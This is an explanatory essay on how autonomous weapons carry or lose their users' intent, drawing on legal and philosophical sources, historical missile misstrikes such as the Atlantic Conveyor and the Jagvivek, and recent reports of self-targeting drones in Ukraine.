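# Projected Intent and the Delegation of Lethal Decisions to Autonomous Weapons

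## What does it mean for a weapon to carry its user's intent?

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Landmines, the automatic guns that protect warships from incoming missiles, and a few of the attack drones now flying in Ukraine all meet this definition. Every weapon that works at a distance carries out a decision after leaving the hands of the person who made it, which complicates the common worry that autonomous weapons take over a decision to kill. *Distant intimacy* (Williams, 2015) traces fighting at a distance from spears, slings and bows through artillery to intercontinental missiles. "Projected intent" is the attacker's purpose and choice of target, as the weapon carries them out after release. How much intent a weapon can carry depends on how much its user had decided before releasing it.

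### Four attacks

People who use weapons can all mean to harm an enemy and yet have decided very different things by the time the weapon is on its own. A soldier fires a rifle at a person in plain view. An officer launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. An engineer buries a mine beside a track. A crew sends out a drone with instructions to attack any tank inside a ten-kilometre square during the next two hours.

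| | Which object | Where | When | Whether to attack at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rifle shot | Fixed: this person | Fixed | Fixed: now | Fixed |
| Cruise missile | Fixed as a place; the people there are usually unknown | Fixed | Fixed, give or take the flight time | Fixed |
| Mine | Open: whoever steps on it | Fixed | Open | Open |
| Drone hunting any tank | Open: only the kind of object is fixed | Open within the square | Open within the two hours | Open: there may be no tank |

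When the rifle is fired, almost everything is settled except whether the bullet hits. The missile officer has chosen a location and accepted whatever is there. Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that someone who fires at coordinates 1,000 km away is very unlikely to know whom the missile will kill. But this is mostly ignorance of a fact that somebody watching the building could supply. When the engineer buries the mine, there is not yet a fact about who its victim will be, and Sparrow calls the victim's identity "indeterminate" rather than merely unknown.

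The drone is more like the mine than the missile, because its crew does not know which tank it will attack, where in the square, when, or whether it will attack at all. Unlike the mine, the drone searches for its target, and the crew can describe that target much more precisely than "something heavy enough to press a plate", but the crew still does not choose a particular tank to attack.

Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, attacks radars whose positions nobody knew at launch, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The same article describes a Swedish test in January 2026 in which a small drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the parameters and pressed the start button, but they had not picked the vehicle.

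### Purpose, choice and description

People ordinarily use the word "intent" without distinguishing between a purpose, the choice of a particular target, and a general description of acceptable targets. A commander who sends out a tank-hunting drone has a purpose, such as keeping an armoured column from reaching a bridge by nightfall. The commander might also have chosen a particular tank, like the one at the ford. Or the commander may have seen no tank and have only a general description of what would be acceptable to hit, such as tracked vehicles of a certain shape and heat, within a set area, before dark. For a rifleman, purpose, choice and description coincide so closely that there is no need to separate them.

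With an autonomous weapon, the human describes acceptable targets instead of choosing a particular one. The purpose stays with the human in all four attacks. The weapon holds the description as a target profile, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, says a profile typically includes the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. The weapon strikes when something in its surroundings matches the profile, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes the same division of labour, in which a human frames the selection at the start and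 delegates the decision on the specific target to the weapon.

This shift causes problems when an object fits the description but attacking it would not serve the purpose. Sparrow mentions decommissioned tanks that stand in playgrounds for children to climb on. No commander trying to save the bridge would choose to hit one, yet the description "any tank in the area" includes them. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that some existing anti-tank systems search by sound or ground vibration and may attack construction or farm machinery by mistake. Someone who chooses targets one at a time can check each against the purpose, but whoever writes a description has to do that checking in advance, for objects nobody has seen yet.

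There seems to be no established theory, legal test or military doctrine called "projected intent". The philosopher Sparrow comes close to the idea when, in an argument about whether autonomous weapons can respect the people they kill, he allows that some of them may be merely "transmitting the intentions" of those who command their use. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) has the nearest official wording. It reports a widespread view that humans must stay involved enough to preserve "a direct link between the intention of the human" and the weapon's eventual operation. Neither wording settles which intention the weapon has to carry. If the user's purpose is enough, even a mine can have a link of sorts to the engineer who laid it. But no autonomous weapon has the link if the intention must be a choice of a particular target, because the user never made that choice.

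### Following intent without being under control

A weapon can follow a person's intent while nobody controls it. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, illustrates this with archers. An expert controls the shot by sensing the changing wind and releasing the arrow during a lull. A novice may want to hit the bullseye just as much, but shoots rashly and lacks the control to do it. If an arrow has stabilisers that return it to the path the archer set whenever the wind pushes it off, no human controls it in flight, yet it follows human intent more faithfully than a plain arrow would. Devitt's real examples are Tomahawk cruise missiles and loitering munitions (weapons that circle before they strike) when they hold to a target that a human has selected.

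This is a good answer to anyone who counts every automatic function as a decision lost to the machine, but it does not cover the tank-hunting drone. The archer chose the target before releasing the arrow, and the stabilisers only keep the arrow on course to that target despite the weather. The drone is more like an arrow that flies into a wood to find any deer, which would need a separate defence.

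Devitt then considers a harder case, in which a child walks into the building after the missile has left. For most of the history of such weapons, people have accepted such a death as terrible but not immoral, since those who fired had acted on the best knowledge they had. A missile that could detect the child and abort looks like an improvement, but it would abandon the target its user chose for the sake of what the user presumably wanted overall, so the user's choice and purpose would conflict. Devitt also imagines a weapon that works out, faster than a person could, which corner of the building to strike to do less harm. Devitt asks, but does not settle, whether that weapon would still be under "meaningful human control", the disputed standard for how much understanding and influence a human must keep over an attack.

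### The working vocabulary

Activation is the last human act needed before a weapon can attack. This is usually the launch, or the arming of a mine, but it can come later. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) imagine missile-armed drones that are sent out only to observe. After the drones find enemy positions, their overseers activate them by switching them to a strike mode, and they attack.

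A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a cruise missile, attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that a human has selected. The ICRC likewise does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has defined beforehand. Even drones used in the same war can differ in this way. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* contrasts the standard practice, in which an operator designates a target and software tracks it for the last seconds, with a drone that its operators sent to an area to find a target in a category it had learned to recognize.

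Military writers also classify weapons by the human's place in a "loop" of sensing and firing. A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can only stop it, and out of the loop if they can do neither. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) uses a pistol to illustrate the first position and a sentry gun to illustrate the last. According to the entry, a commander's ability to switch off the sentry gun would seem to put them on the loop, but humans monitor and react so poorly compared with the machine that on and out of the loop differ only in degree. Usage also varies. The entry puts a self-aiming rifle on the loop, although the rifle will not fire until a human has selected the target, which by the definitions above puts the human in the loop. As Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026) notes, these labels are not agreed legal categories.

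The loop labels also give little information about what a person chose to attack, because they describe only that person's chance to permit or prevent an attack. A cruise missile that can no longer be recalled may still count as having a human in the loop, because someone approved that attack on that place. An automatic gun with an attentive supervisor has a human on the loop but still fires at objects the supervisor did not pick. It is an autonomous weapon, and the US Department of Defense's definition, which is the most cited, expressly includes such supervised systems.

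The laws of war limit what a target description may contain and where a commander may use it. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. Wood takes both rules from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and stresses that neither forbids every attack expected to kill civilians.

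The rifleman applies these rules to one person at one moment, whereas the drone crew has to apply them in advance to every strike that might follow. The ICRC and Wood disagree about how strictly the crew must do this, and so, in effect, about how loose a description the law permits. The ICRC holds that users must ensure that every possible strike is lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Wood is more permissive. He holds that the possibility that an anti-tank weapon will hit a bulldozer does not by itself make its use unlawful, and that much depends on how many civilians are likely to be there, how badly the attacker needs the enemy armour destroyed, and whether a more discriminate weapon is available.

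### The dispute over what counts as autonomous

The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Many governments have adopted similar definitions, but *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition and no benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Much of the literature treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The ICRC (2016), for instance, considers weapons more autonomous when they have more freedom of action in time or space.

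Lundgren and Wood call the American wording the "standard view" and find it too broad. It covers landmines and the radar-seeking missiles that armies have had for decades. Read literally, it also covers combat dogs, human soldiers, and a propaganda chatbot that picks people online and posts messages at them. They propose limiting the definition to machines, adding "if properly functioning" so that a broken weapon is still regulated, and specifying as needed how much autonomy the weapon has, in which functions, and whether it is used against people or objects.

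Others have tried to narrow the term by requiring the machine to be more capable. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and in the same document declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not plan to develop any. Under this definition the machine must understand the purpose of an attack, whereas the American definition requires only that it can apply a description. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose its wording so that it could make the declaration. The ministry has since softened that wording.

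They also strongly criticize a 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and perhaps its own rules for doing so. They argue that no army could lawfully field such a weapon, because nobody could test it properly, so the definition settles the ethical debate in advance. This argument seems too hasty, because the definition as they quote it makes the power to change its own rules optional, and an ordinary guided missile changes its internal states all the time.

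Sparrow starts from the user's uncertainty instead, and focuses on weapons that fall between the mine and a full moral agent. People can task these weapons with finding and choosing targets without oversight, and the weapons are complex enough to leave some uncertainty, even when they work perfectly, about what they will attack and why. This condition is meant to exclude the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships. The words "and why" also exclude the mine, since its user may not know who will step on it but does know what will happen when someone does. Sparrow's paradigm case is a weapon whose behaviour comes largely from machine learning. Its user may know exactly which vehicle is in front of the sensor and still be unable to say whether the weapon will treat it as a target, and may not even know what description of a target the weapon is using.

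## How does an intention become a machine's instructions, and where can it go wrong?

The commander in the earlier example sends out a tank-hunting drone to keep an armoured column from a bridge. Before the drone can attack, people have to turn that purpose into a type of target, turn the type into a target profile, and set an area and a time limit. Once the drone is in the air, its software detects objects, classifies them, and attacks or aborts. Each of these steps leaves out some of what the commander wanted.

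Navies use the term "kill chain" for a similar sequence. Kraska (2025), in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea in the New Era*, describes it as locating a target, communicating that information to the weapon, launching the attack and striking. Someone has therefore found a particular ship before the launch, whereas the tank-hunting drone is launched before its target has been located.

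### Before the launch

The commander's purpose never enters the machine. That purpose implies conditions the commander would hardly think to state, because any competent subordinate would supply them. If the column turns round, its crews surrender, or engineers blow up the bridge at noon, there is no longer a reason to attack. A pilot who had heard the order and then saw the ruined bridge would at least radio back to ask whether to go ahead.

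A staff officer then picks a type of target, such as tanks and armoured carriers. This type includes tanks that have nothing to do with the column and omits the column's fuel lorries. Destroying the lorries might serve the purpose better than destroying tanks, because the column cannot get far without fuel, but the officer leaves them out because they look much like the civilian fuel lorries on the same road. The choice of what to attack therefore already depends partly on what a sensor can recognize.

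The legal limits on the attack also have to become instructions. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) explains why this is hard by comparing kinds of rules. A computer command gives an exact condition and an exact action, such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right." Anyone who understands it knows how to apply it. A moral rule such as "always treat people with respect" covers countless situations without describing any of them. Laws mostly fall in between. Soldiers can apply them because they intuitively grasp many distinctions they would struggle to put into words, but a programmer has to spell those distinctions out. Schieman does not claim that this is impossible, and accepts that soldiers often break the laws of war. But with rare exceptions, those soldiers are able to understand what the laws require.

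The largest loss of intent occurs in the target profile, because a profile can contain only what a sensor can measure, and the law does not define targets by measurements. Sparrow gives examples of how appearance can mislead about a target's status. In many current conflict zones, men who take no part in the war carry guns as a matter of honour. Peacekeepers and neutral troops drive military vehicles. A foreign warship may be passing through the enemy's territorial waters. Even an enemy combatant is sometimes an illegitimate target, for instance after surrendering, or when the attack would be disproportionate or use far more force than the objective requires. To judge proportionality, a weapon would also have to recognize and count unarmed people, including children, and a profile of a tank does not cover them.

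The difference between appearance and status is easiest to see at sea, where the law covers ships' conduct in some detail. The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (Doswald-Beck, 1995) lists conduct that can make a merchant ship lose its protection, including sailing in convoy with enemy warships, helping the enemy gather intelligence, and refusing an order to stop. So can carrying weapons that could damage a warship, though not rifles the crew keeps for defense against pirates. A freighter could therefore gain or lose protection several times in one voyage without any change in its radar echo.

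Finally, the officer draws a square around the road and allows the drone two hours in it. These limits replace the words "before they reach the bridge", because the officer assumes that the armoured vehicles in that square during those hours will be the column's. This assumption about the surroundings may be very good, but the officer makes it at launch and the drone does not check it.

### After the launch

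Detection means that something stands out from the background in the sensor's readings. This step misses whatever the sensor does not measure, as well as anything behind a wall, under a net or in smoke. Sparrow adds that the sensor is itself moving, and has to work in cluttered scenes, in poor light and from unfamiliar angles. Missing a family beside a tank is worse than missing the tank, because no later step can take account of people the sensor never registered.

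The software then classifies each detected object by scoring how well the readings match the profile and comparing that score with a threshold. Somebody, perhaps an engineer who will never hear of the bridge, set the threshold beforehand and thereby decided how many mistaken attacks are acceptable for each tank that would otherwise escape. Classification also discards how close the match was, so an object that barely passes becomes a target just like one that passes easily, unless the designers have programmed the software to treat a narrow pass differently.

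People also misclassify targets. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile during an attack in December 2024. Everyone aboard understood that the purpose was to protect the carrier group, but this did not prevent the error. Unlike a human crew, an autonomous weapon repeats a misclassification wherever the same readings recur, and the people who might have noticed the mistake are somewhere else.

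The last step is to attack or abort. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Automating Death* quotes the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which says that a weapon should complete an attack within the time its commander and operator intended, or else stop or request further human input. A time limit is easy to program, but an abort condition for a white flag is much harder to write, and a weapon without a radio link cannot receive news of a recent ceasefire. The weapon can abort only for reasons that somebody foresaw and managed to express as something the weapon can measure.

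### The same weapon in different surroundings

Even if nobody makes a mistake in these steps, the same weapon with the same instructions can be fairly reliable on one road and very unreliable on another. Suppose it detects 90% of the military vehicles it meets and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military. On a road with 10 military and 90 civilian vehicles, it picks on average 9 military and 1.8 civilian vehicles, so 83% of its picks are right. On a road with 5 military and 495 civilian vehicles, it picks on average 4.5 military and 9.9 civilian vehicles, so only 31% are right.

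The commander's intention is the same in both places, and so is the machine. The arithmetic is easier to see as a ratio. Any given military vehicle is 45 times as likely to trigger the weapon as any given civilian one (90% divided by 2%), so

right picks ÷ wrong picks = 45 × (military vehicles ÷ civilian vehicles).

Once civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by more than 45 to 1, most of the vehicles the weapon picks are civilian. If the column has already left and only 500 civilian vehicles remain, the weapon still picks about 10 of them.

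A stricter threshold helps, at a price. Suppose, to invent some figures, that it reduces detection to 60% and mistakes to 0.2%.

| Vehicles in the area | Threshold | Military picked | Civilian picked | Picks that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 military, 90 civilian | Original | 9 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 5 military, 495 civilian | Original | 4.5 | 9.9 | 31% |
| 10 military, 90 civilian | Stricter | 6 | 0.18 | 97% |
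| 5 military, 495 civilian | Stricter | 3 | 0.99 | 75% |

The stricter weapon lets four tanks in ten go by, so the column may reach the bridge. To get back to 83% on the crowded road without missing any more tanks, the engineers would have to cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.18%.

Testers can measure the 90% and the 2% on a range, but not how many civilians will be on a particular road on a particular evening. That number is likely to be highest during fighting, because people flee along the same roads that armies use. It also depends on the size of the square. If the column is already inside, enlarging the square adds civilian vehicles but no tanks.

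The example also favors the weapon by assuming that the error rate is the same everywhere and that the software examines each vehicle only once. A drone that circles for two hours may pass the same tractor many times, from many angles, and each pass can be another chance to misidentify it.

Missiles have repeatedly hit merchant ships that nobody had aimed at, even though the sea should be an easier setting for autonomous weapons than a road. The sea has less clutter, and Sparrow thinks that confining these weapons to narrow settings may make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. The law is also less demanding. Kraska explains that a commander at sea must take "reasonable" precautions to spare civilians, a lower standard than the "feasible" precautions required on land. When weighing civilian harm, the commander counts civilians near the target ship but not those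 aboard it.

### The Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Exocet missiles hit the British container ship Atlantic Conveyor and killed twelve people. Brooks (2022), who had served as an officer on the ship, reconstructs the attack in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* from ships' logs, the official inquiry and correspondence with witnesses.

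The Argentine navy wanted to destroy the two British aircraft carriers, HMS Hermes and HMS Invincible. The British admiral, Sandy Woodward, believed that major damage to either would almost certainly end the campaign. Argentine radar operators at Stanley had watched British jets flying home and estimated the carriers' position from this. Two pilots flew towards that position at low altitude with their radars silent, then climbed briefly twice to look. On the second look they saw two large ships behind a smaller one and selected the largest. Brooks concludes that the ship they selected was probably Hermes, that the other large ship was Atlantic Conveyor, and that the small one was the frigate HMS Ambuscade.

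The pilots released their missiles within 30 miles of the target and turned away. An Exocet of this type flies most of the way by inertial guidance, measuring its own movements and steering to a calculated position. In roughly the last five miles, its radar seeker switches on and searches for a large enough echo.

By then Ambuscade had fired chaff, clouds of material that reflect radar and look like ships to a missile's seeker. Hermes was also firing chaff and had turned its bow towards the missiles, which makes a ship's radar echo much smaller. Operators aboard Hermes reported that the missiles had locked on to their ship. In Brooks's account, the missiles then passed through the chaff and smoke behind Ambuscade, lost their lock and searched again. Hermes was ahead of them, bow-on, and Atlantic Conveyor was to their left, showing its whole side. A lookout on Hermes saw a missile coming straight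 at the carrier when "suddenly it bore to the right" and hit the container ship.

Atlantic Conveyor had no chaff, and the British planned for it to turn its stern to any missile. Instead, Hermes ordered it to turn to a heading of 040 degrees, which exposed its side. Brooks suspects that the intended order was to turn 40 degrees to port, which would have brought the ship from 170 degrees to 130, the correct heading. If so, an instruction between two human crews also failed to convey its purpose that day, because somebody gave a number and left out, or confused, what it measured.

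Woodward and a secret briefing for the British prime minister gave another account, in which there was no carrier in the missiles' path. *Exocet AM.39 / MM.40*, a reference page on the missile, likewise reports that the pilots fired at the first major ship on their radar, which was Ambuscade. Other historians have suggested Invincible. Brooks's version rests partly on witnesses' memories thirty years later, but it fits the pilot's report that he aimed at the largest of three ships. The disagreement matters less here because all the accounts have the missiles meeting chaff and then searching for a new target, and none has the pilots aiming at Atlantic Conveyor.

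The attackers probably meant to hit an aircraft carrier. The missiles' seeker could distinguish a large radar echo from a small one. At launch, "the largest ship there" was a good description of the carrier Hermes, which was longer, wider and bulkier than the container ship Atlantic Conveyor. A few minutes later both ships had turned, and Atlantic Conveyor fitted that description better on radar. The missiles followed their instructions to a ship that the pilots had seen and passed over.

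An Exocet fired at a chosen ship counts as semi-autonomous, a classification that describes what the user intends the weapon to do. That classification no longer fit once the missiles lost their lock, because they then behaved like autonomous weapons and attacked a ship that no human had selected.

The ship was very probably a lawful target all the same, by the tests for when a merchant ship loses its protection that Doswald-Beck's manual set out thirteen years later. It was sailing with warships and had delivered jets to the fleet four days earlier. The minister's answer in Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, lists three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters, ammunition, and equipment for refuelling aircraft among the ship's losses. The commander of the British land forces thought it the most serious loss of the war, so the strike achieved some of what Argentina wanted, though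 it was not the decisive blow. But the seeker did not pick out the ship for any of these reasons. It could not detect helicopters in a hold, and the container ship's echo would have been the same if it had been carrying only civilian goods.

Defenders have good reason to keep using chaff. Schulte (1994), in *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, reviewed the known attacks since 1967 and found that decoys and similar measures defeated every salvo against which an alert crew used them. But Schulte's chronology lists the firing at Ambuscade and the sinking of Atlantic Conveyor as separate events, and the reference page on the Exocet counts the firing at Ambuscade as a successful defence. The defence did protect Ambuscade, but a deceived missile still has its fuel, its warhead and an instruction to find something large, so it can go on to hit another ship.

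Schulte also records that during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, an Indian boat fired two Styx missiles at targets on shore in Karachi harbour. One hit an oil storage tank, and the other hit and sank a British merchant ship.

### The Jagvivek

A Harpoon missile hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek on 12 December 1988, though no enemy was trying to confuse it, as one had been in the Atlantic Conveyor attack. A US Navy F/A-18 from the carrier Constellation had launched the missile at an old target hulk during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile carried no explosive, but it tore into the freighter's superstructure near the radio room and killed a crewman.

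Deseret News' *Navy Missile Accidentally Hits Indian Merchant Ship, Killing 1* (1988) reports the Navy's explanation that the missile had passed near enough to the freighter's path for its seeker "to guide on it instead of the original target". A Navy spokesman said in Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) that the aircraft had launched the missile from beyond visual range of both ships.

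In this case, the attacker clearly meant to hit the abandoned hulk. The seeker could evidently pick out a ship from the sea, but it could not tell the hulk from a freighter with a crew, and nobody had designed the exercise to require that. The Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean to shipping, with four days' notice. If the hulk had been the only ship there, "a ship" would have been enough to describe the target, and a seeker that recognized ships would have found the right one. But a crewed freighter was there too, so the description fitted both.

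The Navy said afterwards that the freighter had entered restricted waters. Its captain, P.M. Mirchandani, answered that he had followed a course given by the missile range, which had told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear of danger. Another Navy spokesman promised to investigate that claim. The Navy also said that surveying the area before firing was standard practice, and that it would be hard to believe nobody had done so. Whichever side was right, somebody was mistaken about who was inside the area, and the missile had no way to correct that mistake. Both newspapers reported that it was guided to the wrong ship, and neither suggested that any part of it had broken.

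### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy had by then run into the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the early 1970s it began developing the Tomahawk as a long-range anti-ship missile, and the first warships received it in 1982. Much like the Exocet, it combined inertial navigation with a radar seeker for the last part of the flight, but it could fly several hundred miles. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the missile, the anti-ship version was "relatively short-lived" because the fleet could not yet identify and target ships at such distances. The missile also flew slower than sound, so a fast ship could move a long way before the missile arrived.

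A missile flying at three quarters of the speed of sound needs about half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles. In that time, a ship making 30 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in any direction, so it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of about 700 square nautical miles. At twice the range, the flight takes twice as long and the circle is four times as large. The seeker could select any merchant ship in the circle, so a longer range has the same effect as heavier traffic because it puts more ships in the circle.

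The land-attack Tomahawk did very well, and the Navy fired 297 of them in the 1991 Gulf War. At the time, the missile navigated by comparing the ground below with stored contour maps, and near the end of its flight it compared the scene with a stored picture of the target. Because buildings don't move, a picture of one building at a known place matches almost nothing else, so the description the missile carries identifies the target nearly as well as the user's own choice did. Ships do move, and the Navy has no such picture of where one will be in half an hour.

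Armed forces have since tried to close the gap with better information. Kraska describes Chinese missiles with a range of about 1,500 km that carry radar and infrared seekers to find moving ships, supported by a network of long-range radars, drones, aircraft and undersea sensors that tracks them. Another approach is to let a person intervene late in the flight. Janes reports an Indian trial of a feature that keeps a human in the loop, in which a helicopter launched an anti-ship missile towards several vessels lying close together. The missile locked on only after launch and hit a small ship, which would have been unlikely under a rule of "take the largest echo".

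### Target profiles that nobody wrote

The Exocet's rule is to search near a given position for a large radar echo. The rule is crude, but anyone who reads it can work out that a container ship beside a carrier is in danger. Many newer weapons recognize targets in images, and their designers do not write the rule themselves. They collect many pictures, label the ones that show tanks, and let a program adjust a very large set of numbers until its answers match the labels. The finished program gives each new picture a score. The adjusted numbers are now the target profile, and they contain no written description of tracks, a turret or a gun.

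This can be a large improvement. A program that has learned the shapes of ships might well have told a container ship from an aircraft carrier, or a freighter from a hulk. In 2016, perception was a hard engineering problem, and Sparrow doubted that a machine could reliably tell a man with a rifle from a man with a folded umbrella. By 2024, Schieman counted image recognition among the breakthroughs that had made people optimistic about AI.

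Better recognition does not solve the problem that a target's appearance can differ from its status. A program that correctly labelled Atlantic Conveyor as a container ship might have spared it, although it was carrying helicopters to a war. If a program can correctly label a tank, it will give the same label to a tank whose crew is climbing out with their hands up. The Modern War Institute (2026), at the US Military Academy, tells officers that current machine learning produces algorithms that detect patterns, and that these may not be the best tool even for a task that suits them. An image often contains no pattern that shows whether a vehicle belongs to the column or whether a ship has refused an order to stop.

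Learned profiles also fail in ways harder to foresee. An engineer can guess that a written profile based on engine noise or ground vibration will mistake a bulldozer for a target. A learned profile may depend on features that nobody considered. If most of the training pictures of enemy tanks showed them in snow, the program may have learned to rely on the snow, and its answers will seem accurate until the snow is gone. Developers can discover this only by testing, and they can test only the situations they think of or happen to encounter.

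That changes what an error rate means. In the vehicle example, a weapon that mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones may not put every civilian driver at the same small risk. It could be right about every civilian vehicle except one model of tractor, which it always mistakes for a tank and which made up 2% of the civilian vehicles in the test. Suppose the weapon is then used in a farming district where that tractor makes up a fifth of the civilian traffic. Among 10 military and 90 civilian vehicles, it will pick 9 military ones and 18 tractors, so 33% of its picks will be right instead of the 83% the test result would predict. The test result was accurate, but the commander who relied on it had no way of knowing that the errors were all of one kind.

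An enemy will look for such weaknesses deliberately, as Ambuscade's crew did when it gave the Exocets something large to chase. The US directive quoted in *Automating Death* requires weapons to work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries". Both sides know roughly what deceives a radar seeker, but an enemy may stumble on a pattern of paint or netting that deceives a learned profile for reasons the profile's makers could not have explained. The Tech4Humanity Lab expects the decisions of such systems to become harder to understand as the systems grow more complex, which makes it harder to find and fix the cause of a bad strike.

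A learned profile also makes it unclear what counts as a malfunction. A weapon malfunctions when it departs from its specification, and we can say with some confidence that the Exocet did not. If a learned profile scores a tractor above the threshold, the software has followed its learned parameters, and there is no written description of a tank that it could have departed from. The developers and the commander can both say that they never wanted this, but neither could have read the profile at any point before the strike and compared it with what they wanted.

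## Who chooses the target when a drone flies without its operator?

In Ukraine, software took over part of the drone operator's work largely because operators kept losing contact with their drones. A typical attack drone in this war is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. Its operator sits several kilometres away, watches the camera's picture and steers by radio. A jammer blocks the steering commands by transmitting noise on the same frequencies.

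A jammer usually has an advantage because it is closer to the drone than the operator is. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the noise arrives 20² = 400 times as strong as the commands. Armies place jammers near whatever they want to protect, so operators tend to lose contact with a drone in the last part of its flight, when steering matters most. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can also break the link, and that most drones then fall out of the sky or drift off course.

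One remedy is to let the drone fly the last stretch alone. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that technicians attach to an ordinary FPV drone. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, such drones steer themselves over the final 100 to 1,000 metres. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes an estimate by the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. That would reduce the average number of drones needed per hit from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half.

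That very large gain explains why both armies wanted the technology. But the estimate covers only reaching a target. It doesn't measure how often a drone that picked its own target would pick a suitable one.

### Keeping to a target and finding one

To lock a drone on to a target, the operator marks an object in the video. The software stores what that patch of the image looks like, searches for the same patch in the next frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. The resulting target profile is a few seconds old and describes one object that a person was looking at. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone keeps flying towards that object. This is called terminal guidance, and the drone is semi-autonomous.

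A drone that finds its own target relies on a learned profile that may be months old, and nobody marks the target for it. It may well use the same camera, computer and recognition software as a drone that locks on to a target its operator has marked. While the link works, the software can outline possible tanks on the operator's screen, and without a link it could attack the best match. Even a drone that has locked on may lose its target behind smoke or a tree, so its designers have to decide whether it should then give up or look for something similar. If it looks for something similar, it can lock on to a different object, as the Exocets did when they hit the Atlantic Conveyor.

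Jamming is a good reason to let a drone follow a target by itself, but a weaker reason to let it find one, because when the link fails in the last kilometre, the operator has usually seen the target already. Outlook India notes that a drone can resist jamming and still need an operator to select and approve its target. In the Ukrainian interceptors it describes, the operator selects an incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor completes it on its own. Some drones also trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the operator's commands despite jamming.

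The case for drones choosing their own targets is stronger if the link fails before anyone has seen a target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Armies have another motive, which Stepanenko mentions in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025): to rely less on human operators. A drone that transmits nothing is also harder to notice, because many detectors work by picking up drones' radio signals.

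Russia's V2U has no operator link. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* says that Ukrainian analysts found no communication parts for operator control in the V2Us they examined, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. The drones also seemed to select targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings.

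On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, reported a similar modification of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. The Molniya is made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam, and carries up to 5 kg of explosive for 30 to 60 km, according to 24 Канал's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* quotes him as saying that the modified drone, which had struck a Ukrainian installation, "had only a camera and a computer". He soon added that Russia was using such drones on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, a city near the front line, and that drone detectors no longer protected anyone there.

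By late October he was describing instructions much like those of the tank-hunting drone. In Новини.LIVE's *Флеш*, he says a Russian drone can be told to find a railway, follow it until it sees a train and attack the locomotive. Another can look for a warehouse, which it recognizes by the building's appearance and the lorries parked nearby. Главком's *Росія почала застосовувати дрони, які самі знаходять цілі* reports his example of a drone that follows a road and picks out lorries and fuel tankers.

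Beskrestnov also says that dozens of these Molniyas attack near Zaporizhzhia every day. It is hard to know how many choose their own targets, because his count covers drones that use "such technologies", by which he means both target recognition and navigation by pictures of the ground. A drone that only navigates by pictures could still be flying to a location that someone gave it. CSIS's undated *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can take a goal and do everything else itself, though it considers the V2U the closest. That requires more than selecting a target without help, so the V2U could fall short of it and still be an autonomous weapon.

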